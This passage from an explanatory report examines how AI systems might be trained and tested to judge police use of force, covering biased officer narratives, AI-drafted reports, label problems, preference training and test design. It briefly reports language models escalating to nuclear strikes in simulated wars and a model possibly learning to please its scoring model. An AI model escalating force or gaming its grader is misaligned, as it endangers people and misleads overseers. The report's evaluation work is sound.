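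The correction works only if the files record which men were agitated. If officers noticed clenched fists but didn't write it down, the developer's estimate returns to 10%. If officers had never stepped back from an agitated man, weighting could not make up for the missing cases. The estimate also depends on so few people that one more injury among the 20 agitated cases would raise it from 17.5% to 20%.

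The problem is worse because most encounters involve a series of decisions. If a system and an officer would agree half the time at each of ten steps, they would agree on all ten in about 1 encounter in 1,000. A department with 1,000 such files would have roughly one that recorded the outcome of the system's whole plan.

Differences between officers may be more useful. If the rota decides who answers a call, and one officer uses force half as often as a colleague, a developer can compare what happened on all their calls, including those that ended without force. Goncalves and colleagues rely on similar variation in arrests. This would estimate the average effect of sending the officer who uses less force, though the two may also differ in other ways. The randomised training trial in Louisville provides firmer evidence, but neither method can establish how a particular call would have gone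 with a different officer or different training.

### The officer's own account

The officer under review usually writes the narrative, and may lose a job or face prosecution over what it contains. Some errors will be honest, since people under stress misremember. Deliberate or not, the errors probably tend to favour the officer. A system could average out random errors over thousands of files, but when most errors favour the same side, more files only make the system more confident in the wrong answer.

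In another incident from the Chicago protest case, agents in Albany Park reported that a cyclist had thrown a bike at them. Judge Ellis of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found from the video that agents had taken a protester's bike and thrown it aside, after they had already used tear gas. The Department of Homeland Security had publicised the agents' version. A government witness in the case, who had been in the field only four or five times during the operation, said he had based much of his sworn statement on force reports. Ellis's findings no longer have legal force, but they show how one account can be repeated in several documents. A system that treated a report, a sworn statement and a press release as separate evidence would count the same claim three times.

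A system trained to predict findings from officers' narratives would also learn which phrases tend to get an officer cleared, such as a claim that a crowd was growing hostile. Officers could learn those phrases too, and would have more reason to use them once software reviewed their reports. A safer system would describe the video first, then check the narrative's claims against it.

### Reports drafted by AI

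Some narratives may no longer be the officer's own words. In a footnote, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois describes body-camera video of an agent asking ChatGPT to write a narrative for a report from one brief sentence about an encounter and several images. Fortune (2025) presented this as agents using AI to write force reports, but Judge Ellis, who wrote the opinion, did not specify the kind of report. She wrote only that if agents used ChatGPT for force reports, this would further undermine their credibility and might explain the reports' inaccuracies.

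One recorded instance can't show how common the practice is, or that it caused any of the errors she found. The practice is still dangerous, because a sentence and a few pictures don't contain enough facts for a full narrative. A language model has to leave gaps or fill them with whatever usually appears in such reports. If reports usually mention a hostile crowd, the model may add one.

Tools that draft from a complete recording have more information to use, but there is little public evidence on how accurate their force reports are. The closest measurements come from the British video test described earlier, in which AI systems listed events that the footage did not support and attributed speech to the wrong people. Drafting tools might make more or fewer such errors. An officer who checks the draft could catch some of the mistakes, but could also start to remember events as the draft describes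 them.

That would damage evidence that American courts need. The test in *Graham* depends on the facts as the officer knew them. Digital Watch's *AI use by US immigration agents sparks concern* cites experts who warn that AI-written accounts are risky where courts rely on the officer's recollection. If ChatGPT supplies the sentence "I feared he was reaching for a weapon", a reviewer can't tell whether the officer feared it at the time.

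AI-written reports would also contaminate later training data. A system trained on them would learn partly from another system's guesses about what reports normally contain, and could repeat those guesses in new reports. Departments could reduce the problem by having officers record their own account before they see a draft, and by keeping the prompt, the images and every version of the text. Minnesota Lawyer (2025) reports that agencies lack clear policies on this. Even with a good policy, departments would miss an officer who used a chatbot on a private phone.

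### When almost every finding clears the officer

Findings against officers are rare, as Sutton and Dahir noted of police shootings. Most force may well be lawful, but a developer can't tell from the findings whether excessive force is rare or reviewers rarely recognise it.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 incidents involve excessive force, and reviewers mark only 2 of those 20 as excessive. They clear the officer in the other 998. A developer tests three systems against the reviewers' labels:

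| System (invented numbers) | Agreement with the labels | Excessive incidents found |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "justified" | 99.8% | 0 of 20 |
| Copies the reviewers exactly | 100% | 2 of 20 |
| Judges every incident correctly | 98.2% | 20 of 20 |

The system that is always right gets the lowest score, because the test counts an error each time it disagrees with the reviewers about one of the 18 incidents they missed. A developer who chose the system with the highest score would instead pick one that missed at least 18 of the 20.

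Giving the two "excessive" labels more weight in training would stop the system from always answering "justified", but it would learn what excessive force looks like from only two cases. The developer could also treat "excessive" findings as reliable and "justified" ones as unchecked. That works if reviewers catch a random tenth of the excessive force, because the cases they catch then resemble the ones they miss. More likely, they catch incidents that a bystander filmed or that put someone in hospital. The system would learn to treat bystanders and ambulances as signs of excessive force, and would miss a needless Taser shock in an empty stairwell.

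A better remedy is to have an independent panel relabel the incidents from the video without seeing the department's findings. If 2% of incidents involve excessive force, the panel would have to watch about 10,000 to find 200 examples. It could save time by watching every incident with a complaint or a serious injury and a random tenth of the rest, then counting each incident in the random sample ten times when estimating totals.

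The new labels would contain mistakes too. Suppose the panel correctly marks all 20 excessive incidents but also marks 1% of the 980 justified ones as excessive. About 10 of the 30 "excessive" labels, or a third, would then be wrong. A second panel could check those 30 incidents with fairly little work.

Relabelling also requires footage, which may be missing for the incidents that matter most. In Chicago, Ellis had to order federal agents who had cameras to turn them on during enforcement operations. Where footage exists, the panel of experts or local residents should review it in stages. They should hear the radio messages the officer heard, watch up to the moment of force, and record a judgment before seeing whether the man was holding a knife or a phone.

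## Learning from people's judgments of police conduct

Developers can have people judge each police encounter against a stated standard and train a system on those judgments, rather than on what officers did or what their departments accepted. The system also learns the raters' views and mistakes, so the choice of raters matters as much as the training method. The largest studies of this approach are about whether stops were lawful or officers were respectful, which are different questions from whether force was proportionate.

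### Three ways to use a judgment

Suppose the officers at the doorway fired a Taser after 40 seconds of unanswered orders. They had a shield and room to move back, and they knew the man was alone. A panel finds that using the Taser was unnecessary. A developer could use that finding in three kinds of training.

| Method | Input | Target | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | An account of the encounter | "Unnecessary: the officers could have moved back behind the shield" | The model relies on a detail that often accompanies the verdict |
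| Preference optimisation | The account and two draft reviews | Favour the draft that mentions the shield over one that says the man's silence justified the Taser | The model learns which draft is better, but not whether either is acceptable |
| Training on a written policy | The account and a rule to use cover before force where it protects people as well | A review that the model has corrected against the rule | The model misreads the rule and repeats the mistake in every example |

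In supervised fine-tuning, the developer takes a language model that can already read and write and trains it further on examples with answers. For a choice such as "excessive" or "justified", the usual measure of error is cross-entropy:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the labelled answer)

If the label is "excessive", a model that gave that answer a probability of 80% has a loss of 0.22, and one that gave it 10% has a loss of 2.3. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. If 70 of 100 people judge the same force excessive, the loss is lowest when the model gives "excessive" a probability of 70%. Its output then predicts the share of these people who would call the force excessive, so it is only as good a guide to the law as their judgments are.

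The model may also learn a shortcut. If the panel often finds force unnecessary when the person is in a mental health crisis, the model may treat any mention of a crisis as a sign of excessive force. If officers used a Taser on a man in crisis while he was stabbing someone, the model could then classify the force as excessive.

Preference optimisation uses comparisons instead of single answers. One common version, direct preference optimisation, compares the model in training with a frozen copy of its earlier self. For each draft, let r be the natural logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one. The loss for a pair is

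loss = −ln σ(β × (r for the preferred draft − r for the rejected draft))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting the developer chooses. At the start both values of r are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred draft and halving that of the rejected one reduces the loss to 0.63.

This formula does not account for whether the preferred draft is good. If one draft recommends a gun and the other a Taser, judges will usually prefer the Taser, and the model will learn to rank it above the gun even when officers should have stepped back. The developer can reduce this problem by including drafts that recommend showing restraint and by letting judges reject both drafts in a pair.

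Training a model on a written policy requires fewer human labels. The model drafts a review, criticises it against the policy and rewrites it, and the developer trains on the rewritten version. Anthropic researchers introduced a well-known method of this kind, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A city could publish the policy so that residents could read the rules the system had learned from. But the model still has to interpret the policy, and if it mistakes silence for active resistance, thousands of training examples will contain that error unless people check a sample.

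### Forty thousand stops and one legal question

*Prose and Cons*, by Abrams and Choi, provides the best evidence that a model can learn a legal judgment about police. In the United States, an officer may stop someone only with reasonable suspicion of involvement in a crime. To frisk the person (pat them down for weapons), the officer also needs reasonable suspicion that they are armed and dangerous.

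Officers in one large city wrote a short narrative for each of about a million pedestrian stops between 2012 and 2023. Under an agreement that followed a lawsuit, lawyers for the plaintiffs read a random sample and marked whether each narrative showed reasonable suspicion. This produced clear answers for 41,332 stops, each judged by a single lawyer. They rejected one narrative that described little more than a male "acting suspiciously" in front of a high school, and accepted another about a man in a group that had blocked the doorway of a food store.

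Abrams and Choi trained the models on 80% of these stops, adjusted them using another 10% and tested them on the remaining 10%. Each training example for GPT-4.1 consisted of an explanation of the law, the officer's narrative and the lawyer's answer.

| Who or what judged the stops | Agreement with the plaintiffs' lawyers | Largest share of stops it could judge with 95% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 | 90.1% | 85.0% |
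| Fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a much smaller model | 87.9% | 74.6% |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 83.4% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with a written explanation of the law | 81.5% | 17.0% |
| Answering "lawful" every time | 80.3% | None |
| A law student trained for the task | 77.0% | 41.9% |

Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was wrong half as often as a program that always answered "lawful". It was less accurate on the unlawful stops. If the test stops had the same mix of lawful and unlawful stops as the full sample, its published scores imply that it caught roughly 70% of the unlawful ones and labeled the rest lawful.

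On the 85% of stops where the model was most confident, it agreed with the lawyers 95% of the time, which means it agreed with them on only about 62% of the rest. A department could let the model sort the confident cases and have lawyers read the others, but the lawyers would still have to read 150,000 narratives for every million stops.

The city's lawyer also judged 1,311 of the stops and agreed with the plaintiffs' lawyers on 87.0%. The two sides agreed on 65.4% of cases in the eighth where the model was least confident and 95.6% in the eighth where it was most confident. The model therefore tended to be less confident about cases that the lawyers disputed, which is useful if doubtful cases go to a human.

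Abrams and Choi suggest that the model may be close to the best anyone can do, because it agreed with the plaintiffs' lawyers more often than the city's lawyer did. That comparison favors the model, which was trained on tens of thousands of the plaintiffs' lawyers' answers. The city's lawyer worked for the other side and was not trying to imitate the plaintiffs' lawyers.

GPT-5.2 received detailed instructions on what does and doesn't amount to reasonable suspicion, yet it scored barely higher than always answering "lawful" would. In this case, a written standard was a poor substitute for labelled examples. Training on a written policy could still be useful, since GPT-5.2 only received the standard as a prompt, and newer models may apply it better. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 may also owe part of its lead to learning these particular lawyers' habits. In an earlier version of the study, Abrams and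 Choi tried short lists of rules of thumb for officers, which also worked less well than a fine-tuned model.

With the model, they could estimate the legality of all the roughly one million stops, too many for any team of lawyers to review. Stops of Black people were 1.0 percentage point more likely to be unlawful than stops of white people by the same officer, after controlling for time and place. Replacing the worse half of officers with average ones would have cut the share of unlawful stops by only 2.5 percentage points. If a similar model worked for force, a city could use it to find out whether its problem was a few officers or the way the whole department operated.

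All of this depends on officers' own accounts. Abrams and Choi argue that officers had little incentive to lie because unlawful stops rarely had consequences. They also say the department checked the narratives against body-worn video. The first argument would weaken if a department used the model to discipline officers. It is even weaker for accounts of force, because officers have more to lose.

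### Why force is harder to grade

A system that only reads text is better suited to judging stops than uses of force. An officer must be able to state facts that justify a stop, so a narrative without any is itself evidence of a legal fault. Judging force depends much more on what happened. The sentence "he lunged at me" may be well written but false, and it doesn't show how far away the man was or whether the officer could have shut the door.

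Performance dropped sharply on the harder question of whether a frisk was lawful. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 agreed with the lawyers on 80.8% of frisks, when always answering "lawful" would have scored about 74%. It could maintain 95% agreement on only 43.5% of the frisks. Part of the drop may come from having fewer examples, since the lawyers had labelled only 7,795 frisks.

The instructions for judging frisks list a refusal to take one's hands out of one's pockets as a fact that can help justify a frisk. The man in the doorway is doing something similar. Even if his refusal justified frisking him, using a Taser on him would raise further questions about what else the officers could have done and how badly he might fall. A system that was right 90% of the time on each of three such questions, with independent errors, would get all three right only 73% of the time.

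Grades are also harder to compare than yes-or-no answers. *Challenging the Ordinality of Police Use-of-Force Policy* (Mourtgos, Adams and Baty, 2021) found in a national survey experiment that the public doesn't rank types of force in the order police policies assume. Two people who both give an officer's force a 4 out of 5 may therefore be using different scales. Concrete questions, such as whether moving back would have protected everyone equally well, should give a developer more consistent labels.

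### Respect in Los Angeles traffic stops

People who rate police conduct can also explain their ratings, and a model can learn from the explanations. *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops* (Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026) drew on body-worn video of 1,008 Los Angeles traffic stops from 2021 and 2022. For a subset of the stops, 27 people rated how respectful the officer and the driver were on a scale from 1 to 5 and wrote down their reasons.

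| Group | People | Sets of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement experience | 5 | 300 |
| A history of arrest or imprisonment ("justice-impacted") | 2 | 190 |
| Neither | 20 | 872 |

The researchers trained a model to predict how a particular person would rate a stop and why. The model received the transcript and the person's group, age, race and gender.

To compare explanations, the researchers wrote a checklist of things people mention when they judge respect. It covers emotion, professionalism and communication, with items such as apologising, opening with an order or explaining the reason for the stop. It also includes context, such as hidden hands and threats, that may change how someone judges the officer's behaviour. A second language model ticked the items that each explanation mentioned. The score, out of 100, measured how much the checklists for the predicted and real explanations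 overlapped.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on people's ratings and reasons, then gave it 10,612 preference pairs. In each pair, the preferred text was a person's own explanation or a paraphrase of it. The rejected text was model-written and missed or invented too many rubric items.

Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. Training on the preference pairs then raised the explanation score from 65.3 to 67.4 for officers and from 68.1 to 69.9 for drivers, but left the overall accuracy of the ratings about the same. For people in neither special group, the average error in predicting officer ratings rose from 0.57 to 0.64 points. Preference training without fine-tuning first gave no consistent benefit.

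These gains are small, and the language model that scored the explanations had also helped select the preference pairs, so the trained model may partly have learned to mention what the scoring model scores highly. A developer who used this method to train judgment about the use of force would need people to check some of the final explanations without using the scoring model.

A judge's group affected the ratings. Judges with law enforcement experience rated officers about 0.53 points higher, and drivers 0.84 points higher, than judges in neither special group. The two justice-impacted judges also rated officers higher, by 0.55 points, but another two people with criminal records might have rated them lower, so this result is very weak evidence about justice-impacted people in general. Age, race and gender had no significant effect, though 27 judges could easily be too few to detect one.

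Respect is also different from proportionality. An officer can apologise to the man in the doorway and then fire a Taser unnecessarily, or swear at him while sensibly moving behind a shield. The Los Angeles stops involved little serious force. Golazizian and colleagues list 415 handcuffings, 40 cases of officers pointing a gun at someone and three of officers pulling someone out of a vehicle, but no Taser shocks, baton blows or shots. Their model also worked only from transcripts, which could include an officer's order to show a hand but not an image of the hand.

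### What viewers saw in a police chase

Better footage won't necessarily make judges agree. In 2001 police near Atlanta recorded Victor Harris driving at 73 miles per hour where the limit was 55, and he refused to pull over. After a chase of about six minutes, Officer Timothy Scott rammed Harris's car, knowing that this could kill or seriously injure him. The crash left Harris paralysed from the neck down.

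In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the US Supreme Court ruled for the officer by eight votes to one. The majority posted the police video online and said that it discredited Harris's account so thoroughly that no reasonable jury could have believed him. In *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009) told about 1,350 American adults the facts that both sides accepted, then showed them the video.

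They asked whether the danger Harris posed justified ending the chase in a way that put his life at risk, which is very close to a question about proportionality. About 75% said it did. They also asked whether police should have given up the chase and tried to arrest Harris later, which is closer to a question about necessity. On that question, 45% thought the chase had not been worth the danger to the public. A dataset with a single label, "justified", would lose the difference between these two answers.

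Viewers' answers on the use of deadly force also varied with their background:

| Group | Average agreement that deadly force was justified (1 to 6) |
|---|---|
| White / Black | 4.55 / 3.51 |
| Republican / Democrat | 4.82 / 4.07 |
| More hierarchical / more egalitarian values | 4.73 / 4.14 |

Only about 80 of the viewers were Black, so the average for Black viewers is less precise. Kahan and colleagues attribute the differences to people's tendency to see disputed facts in ways that fit their group's values. All the viewers watched the same footage, so a second camera might not have made them agree.

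Group membership still predicted individual opinions poorly. A statistical model that included race, income, politics, values and several other characteristics explained only about a tenth of the variation in answers about deadly force. The study also covers only one chase. Viewers knew before watching that Harris had been paralysed, which may have made the ramming seem more dangerous. They also answered alone, whereas jurors would have discussed the video first.

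Some factors that influence the public's judgments should not influence a legal one. Fridell and Marier, in *The Impact of Suspect Race and Precipitating Incident on Community Members’ Assessments*, surveyed 3,600 adults and found that the suspect's race affected how reasonable respondents thought deadly force was. A system trained on such answers could learn to apply different standards by race. *Force and Fallout* tests a model in which the public considers, among other things, whether force was avoidable and what motivated the officer. Whether force was avoidable is close to whether it was necessary, but the officer's motives are irrelevant under *Graham*.

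In *Justifying violence*, a survey of 186 Americans, political ideology predicted support for excessive force but not for reasonable force. The survey is small, but if the result holds, the politics of the people judging police conduct will affect the labels most in cases of excessive force, which a reviewing system most needs to catch.

### When the judges disagree

A developer could settle disagreements by majority vote. This takes little effort, cancels out individual mistakes and counts each judge equally, but the result can depend on who is on the panel. Although 75% of the public thought the ramming was justified, about one in ten random panels of five would have found it unjustified. The public split 55 to 45 on whether the chase was worth the danger, and about four in ten such panels would have gone against the overall majority.

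A majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was. If 70 of 100 people call a Taser shock excessive and the developer trains on "excessive" alone, the model learns to predict "excessive" with near certainty in a case that divided them. Training on the 70% figure avoids this, but it doesn't help a minority that is always outvoted. For example, Black residents might hold one seat in ten on a panel in a city where police use force on them more often than on others.

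A court or police oversight board could decide the labels instead. It can give reasons, apply one standard across a city and answer to the public for the result. Kahan and colleagues list further arguments for letting a court settle a case like Harris's. Juries might reach inconsistent verdicts, crediting some groups' views could make policing harder, and chase policy might be a matter for elected legislators. Kahan and colleagues are not fully convinced by any of these arguments, but prefer them to the Supreme Court's claim that only one view of the chase video was reasonable.

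They object that the Court dismissed as unreasonable a view held by many people with shared experiences and values, who then had little reason to accept the decision. An authority can avoid this by acknowledging the disagreement when it rules. Each ruling takes time, so the authority will still produce few labels, and its members may disagree too, as in *McCann*, which was decided by ten votes to nine.

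Golazizian and colleagues predict each person's answer in light of their group, so they don't have to choose between people's judgments. A police chief could use separate predictions for residents and officers to learn how each group is likely to see a new Taser tactic before adopting it. Such predictions can't decide whether an officer broke the law, because the same shock can't be both lawful and unlawful, so somebody would still have to choose which prediction to use.

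Group labels are also crude. Golazizian and colleagues warn that treating them as fixed can reinforce stereotypes, and Kahan and colleagues' results suggest that most disagreement is within groups. Black viewers' average response to the ramming was 3.51, almost exactly the middle of the scale. A model that predicted "the Black view" from that average would misrepresent both the Black viewers who strongly approved and those who strongly objected.

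The system could instead refer a case to a human when it predicts that groups will disagree about it. Abrams and Choi's results partly support this, since their model was least confident where the lawyers disagreed most. Referral keeps the system from deciding questions that people still dispute. But the human who receives the case also has a background and political views, so sending every disputed case to one supervisor would only hide the disagreement again.

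A system that referred cases only when groups reached opposite conclusions would not have flagged the difference between Republicans and Democrats over the ramming, because both groups on average considered it justified. Judges can also agree and be wrong, for example if none of them knows that Taser darts need several feet to spread. A panel would also be too slow to help an officer facing a raised knife.

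A system that reviews force after the event can combine these methods. A legal authority would define the standard and rule on a set of difficult cases. Trained judges from different backgrounds would label the rest, and the developer would keep every judge's answer. Cases on which the system predicts wide disagreement would go to a panel of people. Predictions of how each group would judge a case would help the authority see which groups don't accept its standard, but would not change the verdict on any officer.

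### The missing dataset

A limited search of research papers found no public dataset that labels police use of force as proportionate or disproportionate, though departments and companies may hold private ones. The closest public example is Mustafa and Husain's collection of 27 British police recordings. It tags videos where someone later challenged the use of force in court or at a hearing or inquest. The tag doesn't record whether the challenge was justified, and Mustafa and Husain did not score any system on it. *Corpus-Level Evaluation for Event QA* (2021) provides more than 20,000 labelled sentences about the 2002 violence in the Indian state of Gujarat. Its labels mark whether police killed, arrested or used other force on people, but not whether the force was excessive.

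To build a useful dataset, researchers would ask judges separate questions about the lawful aim, the threat, the less harmful options and the harm. They would have to include encounters in which officers used no force, and record which legal standard the judges applied. They should also let judges answer that the footage doesn't show enough.

Labelling would not be especially expensive. If nine people each spent 20 minutes on each of 1,000 incidents, the work would take 3,000 hours and cost $90,000 at $30 an hour, the most that Golazizian and colleagues paid their judges. Experienced lawyers would cost far more. Getting access to the footage may be harder. The Los Angeles judges had to do all their work at police headquarters because the raw video could not leave the building, and the researchers' contract with the police prevents them from publishing the video.

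## Testing a system's judgment of force

A developer who has trained a system on police files or a panel's judgments still has to test what it recommends in cases that were not in its training data. Most published tests of AI on police work don't measure proportionality, but they reveal some mistakes that a test of judgment about force should look for.

### What the existing tests measure

Police Action Scenarios, from *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026), sounds closest to the task. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude answered 75 questions from official Korean police manuals without access to the manuals. On a five-point scale, the manuals' answers averaged 3.88, while the models' averages ranged from 2.69 to 3.06. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the gap may be much smaller now.

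The models' answers were about as readable as the manuals' but scored 1.4 points lower on factual accuracy, so the test mainly measured whether a model knew Korean police procedure. Of the 75 questions, 51 dealt with investigations and only 13 with the first response to an incident. An officer who knows the manual's rule on Tasers can still misjudge the person he is facing.

Grading is also a weak point. Lee and colleagues used a language model to grade answers and compared its grades with those of police experts. On the five criteria they kept, the correlation was only 0.32 to 0.56, where 1 would mean that the model and the experts ranked the answers identically. When testing a system's judgment of force, people should therefore grade at least a sample of the answers.

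*Using ChatGPT to evaluate police threats, risk and harm* (Halford and Webster, 2024) came closer to testing judgment. Expert practitioners wrote 30 realistic scenarios, and two versions of ChatGPT assessed them using THRIVE, a model that helps police recognise threats and vulnerable people. The newer version did much better, but Halford and Webster concluded that such systems need extensive prompting before anyone can treat their output as accurate. A score like this depends on both the model and the prompt, so a police department should test the exact set-up it plans to use.

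A system can also recommend action that doesn't follow from its own description of a scene. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) showed three older models 928 home-camera videos and asked, in separate prompts, whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. In videos where human annotators saw no crime, Gemini advised calling the police 38.5% of the time and Claude 43.0%. GPT-4 did so 11.9% of the time, excluding its many refusals to answer. When a model advised calling the police, its answer about whether a crime was happening was almost always "no" or unclear.

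Those answers don't necessarily contradict each other, since a resident may sensibly call the police before anything has happened. But officers can't fire a Taser on that basis. A test of force should therefore ask about the threat and the response separately, and count an error whenever the system recommends force against a threat it didn't describe.

In November 2025, British researchers, police and officials held a workshop on evaluating language models for policing. They tried out systems that translate, transcribe, summarise body-worn video and search case files, but none that judges force. In *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues recommend scrutinising errors more closely when they could do more harm. One participant said that the wrong 5% of a transcript could be "the difference between a confession and something innocuous".

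### Six tests of proportionality

A single scenario reveals little about judgment, because a system that always recommends talking will pass any scenario where talking is right. A better test is to change one fact at a time and check whether the recommendation changes when it should and not otherwise.

| Test | Example | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Paired scenarios | The same man with a knife, alone or with a woman in his reach | The recommendation is the same for both |
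| Rising threat | The knife is on a table, then in his hand, then raised, then moving towards someone | The system recommends more force at a lower step than at a higher one |
| End of resistance | He drops the knife and lies face down | The system recommends more force than handcuffing him requires |
| Missing or false information | The radio message mentions a gun, but the video shows a phone | The system still treats him as armed |
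| Changed race or neighbourhood | The same behaviour by a different person or at a different address | The recommendation changes |
| Long encounter | The system chooses every step from the first call onwards | An early choice makes force necessary later |

A tester can also use the rising series to estimate k, the weight a system gives to the harm police impose, because each scenario can state p, the probability of an attack. If the harms are those in the doorway example and the only options are talking and a Taser, the Taser passes once p reaches k ÷ 6. A system that switches from talking to the Taser between p = 0.25 and p = 0.35 therefore acts as if k were between 1.5 and 2.1. A city could compare that range with the value it has published, provided the system uses the harm figures in the scenario.

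To test how a system handles false information, testers could reuse Paul Taylor's simulator experiment on dispatchers' reports almost unchanged, and compare the system's errors with those of the officers who took part. When a fact is missing, the correct answer may be to ask for it, for example by phoning the neighbour. Testers also need to count how often the system refers cases to a human, because a system that refers every case will have no recorded mistakes.

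Changing one word in a scenario may not be enough to detect racial bias. Jain and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to advise calling the police in neighbourhoods with more white residents, even after controlling for what happened in the videos. The models were not told where the cameras were, so they may have relied on clues in the images. The researchers found no matching bias against people with darker skin, so a test that changed only skin colour would have missed the problem. They also note that it is hard to change how "white" a street looks without also changing signs of wealth. Testers therefore need real footage from many neighbourhoods as well as the edited pairs.

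Testers also need many cases to detect small differences in a system's recommendations. Suppose a system recommends a Taser in 10% of cases from one kind of neighbourhood and 12% from another. Testers would need about 3,800 independent cases from each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. They would need fewer with edited pairs, because the two versions of each case differ only in the neighbourhood.

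### Encounters that last longer than one question

A scenario that starts when the man raises his hand tests only the final moment, which was all the Fifth Circuit considered before *Barnes v. Felix*. A long test would start with the neighbour's call and have the system choose where the officers stand, what they say and when they wait. Each choice would affect what happens next.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with groups of students in simulated international crises. The models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions, but in only 16% to 33% of second-round decisions. The students' choices weren't necessarily right, so the drop doesn't prove that the models got worse, but it suggests that testers can't predict a system's later decisions from its first.

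Police material for such a test already exists. For *DeEscalWild*, Hasan, Charu and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of 1,500 real encounters between police and civilians, averaging about 18 minutes each. They trained small language models to play the civilian so that officers could practise calming someone down. A tester could put an AI system in the officer's place.

In the researchers' own tests, however, the simulated civilian always responded to what the real officer had said, so the tests don't show how realistic the simulation would be with an officer who made different choices. The dataset also contains only text, which rarely reveals where someone's hands are.

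To score early choices, a tester could rerun the scenario from each step with a milder choice in place of the system's. In a scenario based on the Milwaukee shooting of Dontre Hamilton, if leaving him alone at the start usually led to a peaceful ending, the tester would record the error at that first step instead of at the shot. This result would depend on how realistically the simulated Hamilton behaved.

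### Scoring one pair

In both versions in the table, a man stands in the hall of his flat, shouting, with a knife raised. Two officers face him from four metres away, behind a shield. In version A he is alone, and in version B a woman is crouching within his reach.

Before the test, an independent panel decides that officers should keep talking in version A and fire the Taser in version B. It sets penalties of 1 for a needless Taser shock, 50 for a needless gunshot and 10 for leaving the woman unprotected. These numbers are invented.

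The tester runs each version 20 times and shuffles the order of the options, because language models often change their answers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models each prompt about nuclear crises five times. All five answers matched on only 43% of the prompts.

Suppose a system recommends talking in 14 runs of version A, the Taser in 5 and the gun in 1. In version B, it recommends the Taser in 14 runs and talking in 6. It is right in 28 of 40 runs, or 70%. Its penalty for needless force is 5 × 1 + 1 × 50 = 55, and its penalty for failure to protect is 6 × 10 = 60. The next table compares it with three other systems.

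| System (invented numbers) | Correct runs | Chance of getting both versions right | Needless force | Failure to protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system under test | 28 of 40 | 49% | 55 | 60 |
| Fires the Taser 12 times in A and always in B | 28 of 40 | 40% | 12 | 0 |
| Always fires the Taser | 20 of 40 | 0% | 20 | 0 |
| Always talks | 20 of 40 | 0% | 0 | 200 |

The top two systems are equally accurate but have very different penalties. A single recommendation to shoot accounts for 50 of the first system's 55 points for needless force. The chance of getting both versions right shows which two systems ignore the woman.

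Adding the two penalties would be a mistake. The system that always fires the Taser would total 20 points and the one that always talks would total 200, so always firing would look far better. But those totals depend on the woman being in danger in half of the runs. If someone were in danger in only 1 of every 100 real calls, always firing would total 99 points per 100 calls and always talking only 10. A department should therefore keep the two scores separate and adjust each for the calls its officers actually get.

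The penalties are value judgments, like k, so the same public authority should set them. It could also compare systems under several plausible sets of penalties. If one system scores best under all of them, the exact numbers matter less.

### Comparing the system with people

A score of 49% is hard to interpret without comparing it to how trained officers do on the same test. If 90% of officers chose correctly in each version, they would get both right 81% of the time, and the system would be much worse than current practice. Each officer should see only one version, since seeing both would reveal the point of the test. Riedman used a similar comparison in a dissertation on school shooting threats, giving six language models the same six fictional threats that 245 officers had already rated.

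Officers' answers show what police would do now, which may not be what the law requires or the city wants. The independent panel should therefore set the standard, and the officers' answers should serve as a comparison. Participants in the British workshop also worried that police evaluators might sabotage a system to protect their jobs. A company testing its own product has an incentive to make it look good.

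Both people and machines should be able to reject the listed options. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 19% of answers about nuclear crises and 39% of answers on other nuclear questions. The models often proposed combining options or attaching conditions to one. In the doorway scenario, a system might suggest asking the man's sister to talk to him, but a test with four fixed choices would not record that suggestion.

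### How many clean trials are enough

A system might recommend a needless shooting so rarely that an ordinary test never catches it. If n independent trials show no such mistake, the 95% upper limit on its rate is roughly 3 ÷ n, by the same rule used earlier for Taser deaths. If the mistake has probability r in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ, and setting that chance to 5% gives an r of about 3 ÷ n.

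If a system makes no mistakes in testing, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. The limit is 1% after 300 trials, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If the system makes one mistake, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and the tester needs roughly 47,000 trials with no second mistake. Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about 20 needless recommendations to shoot each year in a city whose system advised on 200,000 encounters annually.

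The trials also have to be independent. Rewording the doorway scenario 30,000 times would mostly test one situation. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers, but from only 151 basic scenarios, so they sensibly treated the scenario as their unit of analysis. If a model made no mistakes in 151 independently drawn scenarios, a tester could conclude only that it would make mistakes in fewer than about 2% of such scenarios.

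Concentrating on dangerous situations can reduce the number of trials needed. If the mistake could happen only when someone was holding a weapon, and that was true of 1% of encounters, 300 clean trials with weapons would be enough to bound the error rate at 1% in those encounters, or 1 in 10,000 overall. This assumes that nothing goes wrong in the other 99%, which is where the false gun alert over a bag of Doritos would fall.

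Testers can also search deliberately for scenarios that make the system fail, as Ogbonna and colleagues recommend. This finds faults much faster than random trials, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because the tester chose the cases for their difficulty.

### Lessons from simulated wars

Nobody seems to have published a large test of how language models choose between levels of police force, but several researchers have studied the same choice with military force. In Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), language models ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose among 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes.

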